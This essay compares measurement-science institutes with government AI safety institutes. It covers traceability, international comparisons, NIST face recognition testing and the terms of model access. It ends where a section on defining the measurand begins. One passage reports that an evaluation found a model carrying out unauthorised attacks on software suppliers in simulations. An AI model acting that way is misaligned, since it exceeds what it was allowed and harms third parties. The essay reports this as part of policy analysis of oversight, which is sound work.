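# What measurement-science institutes can teach government AI safety institutes about research practice

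## The two kinds of institute and the problem they share

Metrology is the science of measurement, and a national metrology institute keeps a country's measurement standards. Well-known institutes include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the United Kingdom, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) in France. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Governments have founded most of them since 2023. Both kinds publish numbers about products and dangers, and the people who act on the numbers usually cannot check them.

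The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their makers' servers. It found that two leading open models do about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had measured that gap at six to ten months. A minister might base a policy on the figure, and a bank might patch its systems faster because of it, but neither can easily repeat the tests. Someone buying a kilogram of potatoes can't easily check the shop's scale either, but rarely thinks about it. The scale is backed by some 150 years of work on making strangers' measurements trustworthy, whereas AI safety institutes have had about three years to do such work.

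### What a metrology institute does

NPL's position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* describes what a national metrology institute does. Each country has one, which maintains the country's measurement standards and passes their values on to everyone else who measures, with a stated level of confidence. It calibrates instruments for laboratories and companies, assigns values to samples that others use to check their methods, and compares its own standards with those of other countries.

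It also means research, because standards wear out or fall behind what users need. *The Silent Benefactor* (2025), an article from NPL, describes how this happened to the metre, which was once defined as the length of a platinum-iridium bar. By 1960 the bar was not stable enough for the science and industry that would depend on it, so metrologists redefined the metre by the wavelength of light from krypton-86. By 1983 the krypton standard was in danger of falling short too, so they redefined the metre by the speed of light. Both times they made the change before ordinary users had noticed anything wrong.

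### From a shop scale to the kilogram

Metrology has a small working vocabulary, and a greengrocer's scale is enough to introduce most of it.

Suppose a customer puts potatoes on the scale and the display shows 1.000 kg. The *measurand* is the quantity the measurement is meant to determine, in this case the mass of the potatoes. Defining it requires deciding whether to include the bag and the soil on the skins. Two people who haven't agreed on this can get different answers even if their scales are perfect.

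*Calibration* means comparing an instrument with a standard whose value is known. An inspector puts a one-kilogram weight on a scale, sees 1.002 on the display, and records that the scale reads two grams high. The user can then interpret the scale's readings using that record, even though the scale has not been repaired.

The inspector's weight must itself be checked. A calibration laboratory has compared it with a more accurate weight, and has had that weight compared with a standard at the national institute. The institute produces its standard from the definition of the kilogram. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris; since 20 May 2019 it has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature. This documented chain of calibrations, which links a result to a stated reference, is called *traceability*. If one certificate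 is missing, the shopkeeper's scale may still be excellent, but the shopkeeper can no longer show that it is.

*Measurement uncertainty* is a stated range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. Every link in the chain contributes some. To take invented figures, let the scale contribute 1 gram, the inspector's weight 0.05 grams, the laboratory's weight 0.005 grams and the national standard 0.0005 grams. If these contributions are independent of one another, metrologists combine them by adding the squares and taking the square root:

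√(1² + 0.05² + 0.005² + 0.0005²) ≈ 1.001 grams

Nearly all the uncertainty in the potatoes' weight comes from the scale in the shop. Everything above it in the chain adds about a thousandth of a gram. Real chains often look like this, because national institutes usually work with uncertainties much smaller than their customers require. *The Silent Benefactor* describes the system as robust by design, partly for this reason and partly because many countries realise the kilogram independently, and a user can trace a measurement to any of them.

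A weight can't show what potatoes contain. A food laboratory that tests them for cadmium needs a *reference material*, which is a stable, uniform sample with assigned property values, such as a jar of powdered leaves whose cadmium content an institute has determined. The laboratory measures the powder as if it were an ordinary sample. If the result differs from the assigned value by more than the uncertainties allow, the laboratory learns that its method has a problem before it reports any results for potatoes.

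### A treaty, a bureau and an arrangement

National chains would do little for trade if the kilogram in South Africa differed from the kilogram in China. World Metrology Day (2026) commemorates the Metre Convention, a treaty that states signed in Paris on 20 May 1875 to prevent such differences. The treaty founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name), which coordinates world metrology and looks after the International System of Units, the modern metric system. The BIPM has a permanent staff of only about 70, and national institutes do most of the measuring.

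Member states decide policy at the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which meets every four years. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) acts as the executive between meetings. In an update for the World Trade Organization, BIPM (2026) counted 67 member states and 35 associates in June. Azerbaijan, an associate since 2015, became a full member on 17 August, gaining a vote at the conference, according to BIPM (2026).

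Metrology institutes recognise one another's standards and certificates under a separate agreement, the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA), because joining a treaty does not show that a country's laboratories measure well. The first institutes signed it on 14 October 1999, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants*. Its participants now come from more than 100 countries, which account for about 98% of the world's economic output and 85% of its population.

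The arrangement recognises only particular services that an institute declares it can perform. The BIPM lists these capabilities in a public database once they have passed review within the arrangement. Most of the evidence for them comes from comparisons, especially *key comparisons*, in which institutes measure the same thing and publish how far each result is from a reference value. In November 2026 the database listed 262 participating institutes, 1,290 key comparisons, 786 supplementary comparisons and 26,448 recognised capabilities.

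Azerbaijan's national institute, for example, has taken part in 11 comparisons since 2015 and has 35 recognised capabilities. Many participants are more specialised. Of the 258 the BIPM counted in September 2025, only 98 were national institutes; 156 were "designated institutes", laboratories that a country has put in charge of a particular kind of measurement. Canada's include a company that measures the flow of pressurised natural gas, and France's include the Paris Observatory, which is responsible for time. The daily work is unglamorous. On 9 November 2026, the database gained the results of a comparison of 20-kilogram weights between Austria and Slovakia, and of a comparison between Italy and Portugal on calibrating hydrometers, which measure the density of liquids.

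*The Silent Benefactor* argues that cases in which the measurement system has let down its users are very hard to find. The famous measurement disasters, such as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, came from people confusing units. NPL has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the article acknowledges that case studies of systematic failure are not readily available for estimating what a breakdown would cost. But outsiders don't have to take NPL's word for it, because anyone can use the BIPM database to look up what an institute says it can do and which comparisons support the claim.

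### The AI safety institutes

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its technical staff of more than 100, which includes senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is larger than the entire permanent staff of the BIPM.

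Its American counterpart has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) announced in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

"Super intelligence" here means, more or less, artificial intelligence, and is President Trump's preferred term for it. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer revised in November 2026, traces NASA's adoption of the phrase to Executive Order 14434 of 29 September. Metrologists have long used "SI" for the International System of Units, and NIST, which keeps the American standards for those units, now also uses "SI" for the AI systems that CAISSI tests.

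ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of its UK counterpart, AISI. That would give AISI roughly $80 million. The American centre has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is filling in. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists many duties for an organisation of that size. CAISSI is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, assess American and foreign systems, and look for backdoors in models from rival countries. Its national security tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

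The basic unit of work at both institutes is the *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI model can or will do. To test whether a model can break into a company's computers, for example, evaluators build a mock network and decide what counts as success. They give the model instructions, software tools and a limit on how much computing it may use, then run it several times and record how often it succeeds and how far it gets. An evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that different models can take the same test, is called a *benchmark*.

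A model's evaluation score depends heavily on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out its full ability. A model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a large one. Weighing potatoes on a greengrocer's scale involves no such choices. Evaluation scores also lack a reference standard equivalent to the kilogram. Two institutes can run the same benchmark and get identical scores without having shown that the benchmark measures the ability to break into real companies.

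### Measuring without the power to forbid

A regulator makes or enforces binding rules and can penalise those who break them. Metrology institutes generally leave that to others. If a greengrocer's scale reads high, a local trading standards officer handles the case, and NPL's involvement ended several calibrations earlier. NPL wants a similar division of responsibility in AI. In its position paper, it says that the ongoing checking of AI algorithms against rules is probably outside a metrology institute's remit, and it would leave this work to regulators or dedicated organisations that know the field in question.

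CAISI has no regulatory role either. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick, at an awards ceremony in May 2025, presented the centre as a place to go for someone wondering whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it". It works through voluntary agreements with AI developers. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards. CAISI can test models, but it does not prescribe standards. AISI is also a research organisation within a ministry, and its mission is to inform governments, which make the decisions themselves.

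Staying out of regulation helps a measurement body. A company has less reason to hide things from a tester that cannot fine it, and NPL says metrology institutes have the advantage of working across competing companies without self-interest affecting the results. CAISI's position is more complicated because its duties include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Metrology institutes also serve national industry, and NPL writes openly of supporting UK businesses, but lobbying against other countries' rules is a different kind of service. A foreign government reading a CAISI assessment of a Chinese model has reason to keep that role in mind.

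### The Network and its change of name

AI safety institutes also have an international body, though a much lighter one than the BIPM. Institutes and government offices from ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul six months earlier. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

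In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and chose four areas for joint work. Members would share research on risks and capabilities, develop common practices for testing (including joint tests), look for shared ways to interpret test results, and bring in countries at all levels of development. The drafters qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and no member took on an obligation. The founders created only a forum, whereas the Metre Convention gave its members a permanent bureau and a conference with votes, and the CIPM MRA added a procedure for recognising results.

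The members also differ in kind, and one of them is a regulator. The European Union takes part through the European Commission, whose AI Office is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models.

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops the word "safety". The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sign of the group's "evolving priorities" and of the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The UK became the network's coordinator. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the mission as making trust the foundation of progress, and AISI's interim director,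 Adam Beaumont, spoke of helping partners to develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI", but neither explained why "safety" was removed from the name.

This was one of several similar changes. AISI had already dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025, and the American centre did the same a few months later. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group of outside organisations that it had convened around the American institute. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium, with a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

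The change in wording gives some support to the view that governments are losing interest in the dangers of AI. In 2024 the members set out to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI. A year later the UK government described their purpose as measuring and evaluating its capabilities. But a measurement body would also normally choose a name that describes an activity and doesn't promise an outcome. The BIPM's name, for example, refers to weights and measures, not to fair trade. Some of the Network's work has also followed its new name. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measurement and evaluation, which appears among NIST's AI announcements.

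### Where the two kinds of institute already meet

The closest connection is in the United States, where CAISSI is part of the national metrology institute, NIST. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains at a task from an AI system's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft, which came out in NIST's Special Publications series with a comment period of about three months. NIST also sells calibrations and reference materials, accredits laboratories and runs time services.

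Other parts of NIST also evaluate AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that NIST unveiled in July to grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. AI 800-3, a NIST document on the statistics of evaluating language models, argues that results are more valid when evaluators state which statistical model they are using to analyse them, which is advice a metrologist would find familiar.

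Elsewhere the two kinds of institute are more like neighbours. Nine of the Network's ten members are countries, and each has a national metrology institute. These include LNE in France, the National Research Council in Canada, the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, and the Kenya Bureau of Standards. In the UK, NPL has worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that houses AISI, on a tool for comparing AI terminology across countries. NPL is also a founding member of the AI Standards Hub, with the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute.

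Metrologists have also taken up AI themselves. BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* describes a meeting of institute directors where the session on AI was among the most popular. Agnès Delaborde of LNE spoke about using metrology to control generative AI, including how to treat bias and uncertainty and how to certify models. Tobias Schäffter of PTB spoke about reference data and measures of data quality. Data was again the main worry at a 2025 forum summarised in BIPM's *Metrology in the Digital Age*, because errors in measurement data pass into the models trained on it.

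These interests only partly overlap with those of the AI safety institutes. NPL's European projects apply AI to heart recordings, mammograms, signals from wearable devices and pollen classification. Researchers can usually establish the right answer in such work by other means, such as a biopsy after a mammogram or a specialist's examination of pollen under a microscope. An institute that wants to know how much a chatbot would help a would-be poisoner has no such answer to check its result against, and would not want to create one. AI safety institutes are therefore more likely to learn from metrology's older habits of defining, comparing and documenting than from its work on AI.

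Those habits are slow, and NPL concedes in its position paper that the thoroughness of metrology can make rapid development difficult. It also concedes that metrology institutes have less money and fewer staff than the large technology companies, and that most of them probably lack the expertise to study AI's social effects without outside partners. The platinum-iridium bar defined the metre for decades, whereas AISI's comparison of open and closed models concerns a gap of a few months that had already narrowed since the institute's measurements of the year before.

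## Agreeing terms with the companies whose models are tested

Before release, an AI company holds the only copies of its model, and its engineers know best how to get good work out of it. A government institute that wants to test the model early has to ask the company for access and usually for help. Yet ministers and banks value the institute's result because the company did not produce it. If the company can choose the questions, delay the report or withdraw after a bad score, the institute adds little to the company's own announcement.

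Metrology institutes face a milder version of this problem. They charge industry for some of their work and rely on industry engineers for advice, but courts and foreign governments still accept their certificates.

### Who pays for the institute

Congress pays for most of NIST's work, and fees for calibrations, reference materials and other services cover a smaller share. An instrument maker that dislikes a NIST certificate therefore has little financial influence over NIST, whereas Congress and the White House have a great deal.

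The contractor Serco ran NPL for about two decades, until the government took the laboratory back at the start of 2015 as a company it owns. A contractor has to make a profit and renew its contract, and neither gives it a reason to work patiently on a standard that nobody will need for fifteen years. A government-owned company is freer to do such work, though NPL still has to sell services.

LNE is a French public body that also sells product testing and certification to manufacturers. This keeps it close to industry's problems, but a manufacturer that pays for a certification process would like to get a certificate. VSL, the Dutch institute, is a company that maintains national standards on the government's behalf and sells calibrations. Because it is a company, it has reason to neglect unprofitable standards unless the state pays for their upkeep.

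All four take part in the CIPM MRA, whose reviewers don't require any particular form of ownership. Metrologists have in effect decided they can trust a commercial institute if its procedures are good.

AISI and CAISI are government-funded. A loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million to CAISI's 2026 budget, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither institute depends on fees from the companies it tests, so those companies can't threaten to take their business elsewhere, but they can refuse to provide a model. An institute can get an unreleased closed model only from its developer, whereas NIST can buy a thermometer if the maker won't lend one, and AISI could download the open-weight models in its cybersecurity comparison without anyone's permission.

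### Rules that keep customers out of the result

Many of the procedures metrologists rely on come from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory that follows it must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. It must also keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships, and show how it removes or reduces each one. For example, a technician's spouse might work for a customer, or one customer might provide a third of the laboratory's income.

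The standard is less useful as a guide to publishing results. It requires a laboratory to keep a customer's information confidential and to tell the customer in advance about anything the laboratory intends to make public. A company that gets a poor calibration certificate can keep it private. That is reasonable for a voltmeter used in one factory, but it would be a bad rule for a model that millions of people are about to use.

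NIST often signs a cooperative research and development agreement when it wants to do research with a company. Under American law the agency can contribute staff, equipment and laboratory time to such a project, but it can't give the company money. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent case. Scale AI, which builds tests and testing systems for governments and companies, announced an agreement with the American institute in February 2025. In October 2026 the partnership produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as one that might be dangerous, it usually still answered.

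Scale had expertise in building tests, while the government knew more about the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division is sensible, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement. An institute with such a small budget will often have to let others build its tests, and it should then publish who owns the company that builds them.

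A consortium reduces each company's influence, because a company can't easily shape a guideline to suit itself when its rivals are also members. Organisations join the NIST AI Consortium by signing a research agreement with NIST, and the founding members in 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Members may still share an interest in easy tests, so a consortium is better suited to drafting methods than to judging a member's product.

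NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, once protected its impartiality by refusing to discuss brands. Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025) recounts that the bureau tested consumer products only when another agency asked, and reported only on general classes of goods. In 1931, it warned consumers against all powders marketed as extending the life of car batteries. It abandoned the policy in 1950 to say that one such powder, AD-X2, did not work, and its director nearly lost his job in the political fight that followed.

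Under the old policy of naming no products, the maker of AD-X2 could object that the bureau was applying a negative judgment it had made 16 years before he invented his product. The policy also didn't tell buyers which products were good. NIST does the opposite in its tests of face recognition software and names every developer. Under either policy, the institute doesn't choose whom to embarrass. An institute that names only some companies has to defend each choice.

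### How NIST tests face recognition software

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, is the closest thing in metrology to what AI safety institutes do. Companies submit software they regard as a trade secret, and NIST, a government laboratory, tests it and publishes the scores.

A developer begins by signing a contract, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). Someone with authority to commit the organisation must sign it, and so must someone who knows the software. In 2021 NIST wanted ink signatures on paper, posted to Maryland with both signatories' business cards. NIST refuses applications from generic email addresses such as Gmail, and developers must have "a non-trivial web presence". These fussy rules establish who is responsible for the software before its results are published.

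The developer then encrypts the software and sends it as a compiled library, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST promises to protect the library as it does its own confidential information, to use it only for the agreed test, and not to share it without written permission. The product has to be stable, but it need not be on sale.

According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the work that comes next has five steps, and the software normally has to complete each one before starting the next.

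1. *Validation.* NIST runs the software on a few sample images and checks that the outputs match those the developer got at home. This catches installation faults. If the outputs differ, the developer can fix the software or ask NIST to carry on anyway.
2. *Timing.* If the software is too slow, NIST stops and asks for a faster version.
3. *Full evaluation.* NIST runs the software on its own collections of photographs, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, which the developer never sees. It supplies no training images, and the software may not learn from the test.
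4. *Report generation.* NIST calculates error rates for each collection, population group and type of image, and records speed and memory use.
5. *Publication.* NIST posts the results under the developer's name and updates the comparison whenever another product finishes.

If an organisation's software breaks the rules by trying to contact an outside server, NIST stops all tests for that organisation, deletes its reports, and may disclose the violation.

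NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) invites developers from anywhere in the world to a related test of face recognition in video, and participation in that test, at least, is free. By March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the FRTE 1:1 track, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Anyone considering Iris ID's product can look up its results. Its best ranking was 112th, on pictures taken at borders. When NIST set the software to accept only one in a million pairs of different people as a match, it missed 1.08% of the pairs that showed the same person.

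A developer can do little about a bad result. Under the agreement, it can't stay anonymous, bring legal claims over the test or request compensation. It can withdraw without a trace only until NIST receives the software. NIST tells the developer the results but doesn't have to act on the developer's recommendations, and the agreement contains no right to edit or delay the report.

The developer can try again, usually after four months. NIST spaces out submissions to limit how quickly developers can tune their products to the test. The main results list a developer's two newest algorithms, so a poor one drops off once the developer has submitted two more, which takes at least eight months. Its report stays in the archive. This gives the developer a reason to improve the product and stay in the programme.

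The rules also cover advertising. A developer that quotes its results must state that they are not an endorsement by NIST and give the address of the full results. NIST's terms for the 2012 test were stricter, prohibiting participants from using NIST's name in advertisements connected with the agreement.

NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025), which covers fingerprint software, also bans anonymity and requires a gap of 120 days between entries. But NIST's *CHEXIA-FACE 2016 Concept and API*, which describes a test of face recognition on images of child exploitation, allowed developers to take part anonymously. That programme aimed to help developers improve on a difficult task, so attracting them may have mattered more than ranking them publicly.

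Testing on unseen data is now spreading to other kinds of AI. The first phase of NIST's AI Technology Evaluation uses this method in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

Two differences limit how far the FRTE's terms can carry over to the most advanced AI models. First, face recognition software can run on NIST's computers, so NIST controls the whole test. AI companies will seldom let their most valuable models leave their own servers, so the tester's questions pass through the company's machines. Second, face recognition developers need NIST more than NIST needs any one of them, because a good ranking helps them sell to border agencies and police forces, while OpenAI has easily found customers without a certificate from AISI.

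### What AI companies have agreed to

The American institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. The Commerce Department removed its web page on the new agreements the same month.

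AISI has relied on partnerships and memoranda. Its agreement with Microsoft, also from May 2026, covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on society's resilience, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The arrangement with Google DeepMind is better documented because the British government published a text, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*. Under it, the company gives AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and exchanges technical information about their capabilities. The memorandum is voluntary and has a term of 36 months, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*.

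AISI and Google DeepMind also signed a research memorandum in December 2025. AISI expected it to lead to shared data and ideas, joint publications, and initial work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer and on measuring AI's effects on the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models as well.

Fortune (2025) asked Google DeepMind whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, a principal scientist at the company, did not answer directly. He said that the research agreement was separate from the two sides' other dealings, that it concerned future questions more than current models, and that no money changed hands. This is some reassurance, but a research team can also come to depend on a partner for data and joint papers. ISO/IEC 17025 would require a laboratory to record that dependence as a risk and show how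 it was addressing it. AISI could, for example, keep the staff who write papers with a company off the evaluations of that company's models.

Some of the terms that matter most appear only in outline.

Testers need access to models with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison scores zero whether or not it could have answered. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, which has not been trained to refuse, as well as the public version. It also asked to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and for tools for training models further and regular discussions with the company's own testers. Companies have met at least part of this request. In September 2025, AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools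 and details of their safeguards.

AISI's lightest automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. Thorough work with outside experts can take several weeks more. Companies set their release dates under commercial pressure, so AISI designs its experiments and drafts report templates before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but no one yet knows how similar the two models must be.

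AISI aims to report its findings to the company before release, which allows the company to fix weaknesses. The announcements don't make clear whether a company can ask for changes to a public report or delay it. They are also vague about whether companies can record testers' questions. AISI has argued that testers need guarantees against this, since a company with a copy of the test could train its next model on it.

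In February 2024, techUK (2024) reported that AISI would not disclose detailed results or methods because it feared this would help people manipulate its tests. AISI has since become more open and publishes evaluations of named models on its blog, including some unflattering ones. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A company that could veto publication would probably have blocked that report. But AISI still decides case by case what to publish, so readers of its blog can't tell how many finished evaluations never appeared. NIST, by contrast, commits in advance to publishing every face recognition result.

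Companies publish findings too, in the technical documents that accompany their models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. This is good evidence that AISI's testers find real problems, but weaker evidence about the models, because the company writes the document.

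The American centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and AISI has also hired from the companies. The institutes need these people because few others have trained or tested the largest models. But a former employee may still own shares in a company, and a current tester may hope to work for one. American law generally bars federal employees from working on official matters in which they have a financial interest, and British civil servants need clearance to take some jobs after they leave. Even with these rules, someone outside the institute who reads a test report may not know which testers used to work for the company whose model was tested.

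### Goodwill and compulsion

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, which showed AISI how much its access depended on other people's decisions. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The administration reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

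The interruption lasted 17 days. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude from it that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and would need legislation to get one. They recommend that AISI put more effort into work that doesn't depend on early access, such as supporting British testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done.

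The argument for leaving access voluntary is that AISI needs help that is hard to require by law. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to write one that makes the company's engineers mention the prompting trick that doubles the score or the safeguard they are worried about. A company facing a compulsory test would involve its lawyers and supply only what the statute listed, so AISI might learn less from the model.

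This argument is persuasive about advice but much less persuasive about basic access. Tax inspectors and aircraft certifiers have legal powers and still hold useful conversations with the companies they oversee. A law could guarantee access to the model and a minimum testing period, and leave the rest to cooperation. An objection that is harder to answer is that British legislation might not have helped in September, when the obstacle was another government. A company with orders from the British government and a conflicting request from the US government could have delayed its British release, which would quickly have put pressure on a ministry that wants British businesses to have the best models.

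The European Union has moved closer to requiring that companies give testers access. The code of practice that accompanies its AI Act calls for developers of models with "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The United States has kept its arrangements voluntary. The White House said in August 2026 that it had finished a voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it disclosed neither the document nor the measures that testers would use. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that joins has agreed to anything difficult.

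Governments could also encourage participation by buying only models that have gone through a published evaluation. AI companies would then have the same motive as the developers who submit algorithms to NIST's face recognition test. This would require no new power to inspect, but a government would have to go without a good model if its maker refused to take part.

### The clearinghouse proposal

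Another approach would take the choice of tester away from the company. In the Federation of American Scientists memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh complain that safety claims about AI rest on evaluations by the company itself or by outside testers it selected. They argue that nobody relies on a car maker's own judgement of its crash safety, and that public companies have to submit their books to accredited auditors.

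Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so that auditors could report problems without worrying about losing the client. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

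A metrologist would recognise the accreditation part, since NIST already accredits laboratories. Assigning the auditor departs further from metrology practice, because a factory that needs a calibration normally chooses its own laboratory. Assignment deals well with the conflict of interest that arises when an auditor is paid by the firm it examines. It does less to secure access, since a company that dislikes its auditor can stop opting in. A federal body that assigns auditors would also be a tempting target for political pressure, which is a concern raised in the memo.

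Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit hold a pooled fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors combine their money. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make audits compulsory. According to Transformer, frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the American centre would administer the licences. Administering licences would make a testing institute something close to a regulator.

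### Terms worth asking for

The face recognition agreement and the experience of AISI and CAISSI support including the following clauses. Each has a drawback, and some of these drawbacks affect the institute.

| Clause | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The institute publishes a result for every completed test, under the company's name. | Readers can trust that bad results appear too. | Some companies will refuse to take part, and the institute must still leave out dangerous details. |
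| The company sees the draft for a fixed period and may correct facts or flag security risks, but has no veto. | The company can spot mistakes and fix weaknesses before attackers read about them. | Publication takes longer, and the company gets time to prepare its publicity. |
| The company can withdraw only before testing begins. | It can't leave because of a bad score. | Cautious companies may submit fewer models. |
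| The institute gets the public version and a version without safeguards, for a stated minimum time. | Testers can tell inability from refusal and don't have to rush. | The company may have to delay a release, and the institute must protect a more dangerous system. |
| The company does not record test questions or train on them. | The test stays useful for the next model. | The company loses a way to detect misuse, and the institute can't easily check compliance. |
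| The institute uses the model only for agreed tests, but can return to it to correct an error. | The company's secrets are safer, and mistakes don't become permanent. | The company has to keep old versions running. |
| Neither side presents a result as an endorsement or a certificate of safety. | AISI itself considers the science too immature for certification. | Companies get less publicity value from taking part. |
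| The institute takes no fee from the company and discloses joint research and relevant staff history. | Readers can judge conflicts for themselves. | Taxpayers bear the expense, and some recruits will dislike the disclosure. |
| Either side must give public notice before ending access. | A gap like the one in September 2026 becomes visible at once. | Companies may hesitate to sign, and a government can still override the clause. |

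An institute is unlikely to get all of this from a company that is free to say no, so it should bargain hardest for the right to publish. If the testing period was too short or a tool was missing, the institute can say so in its report and readers can allow for it, but only if it can issue the report. It should also offer every company the same published form, as NIST does with developers of face recognition software. A developer that signs away its right to complain then knows that its competitors have signed the same form.

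## Defining what is measured and stating how uncertain it is

After agreeing terms with a company, an AI safety institute still has to decide what claim its test result will support. A score of 60% could describe the model's performance on the tasks in the test, its performance on similar tasks that nobody has written yet, or its usefulness to a real attacker. One test rarely supports all three claims equally well, and each needs a different margin of error.

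### The measurand comes first

Metrologists first define the measurand (the quantity they intend to measure), then choose a procedure for measuring it, and then work out the uncertainty. Uncertainty is a range of values for the measurand, so they can't tell how wide the range should be until they have defined the measurand.

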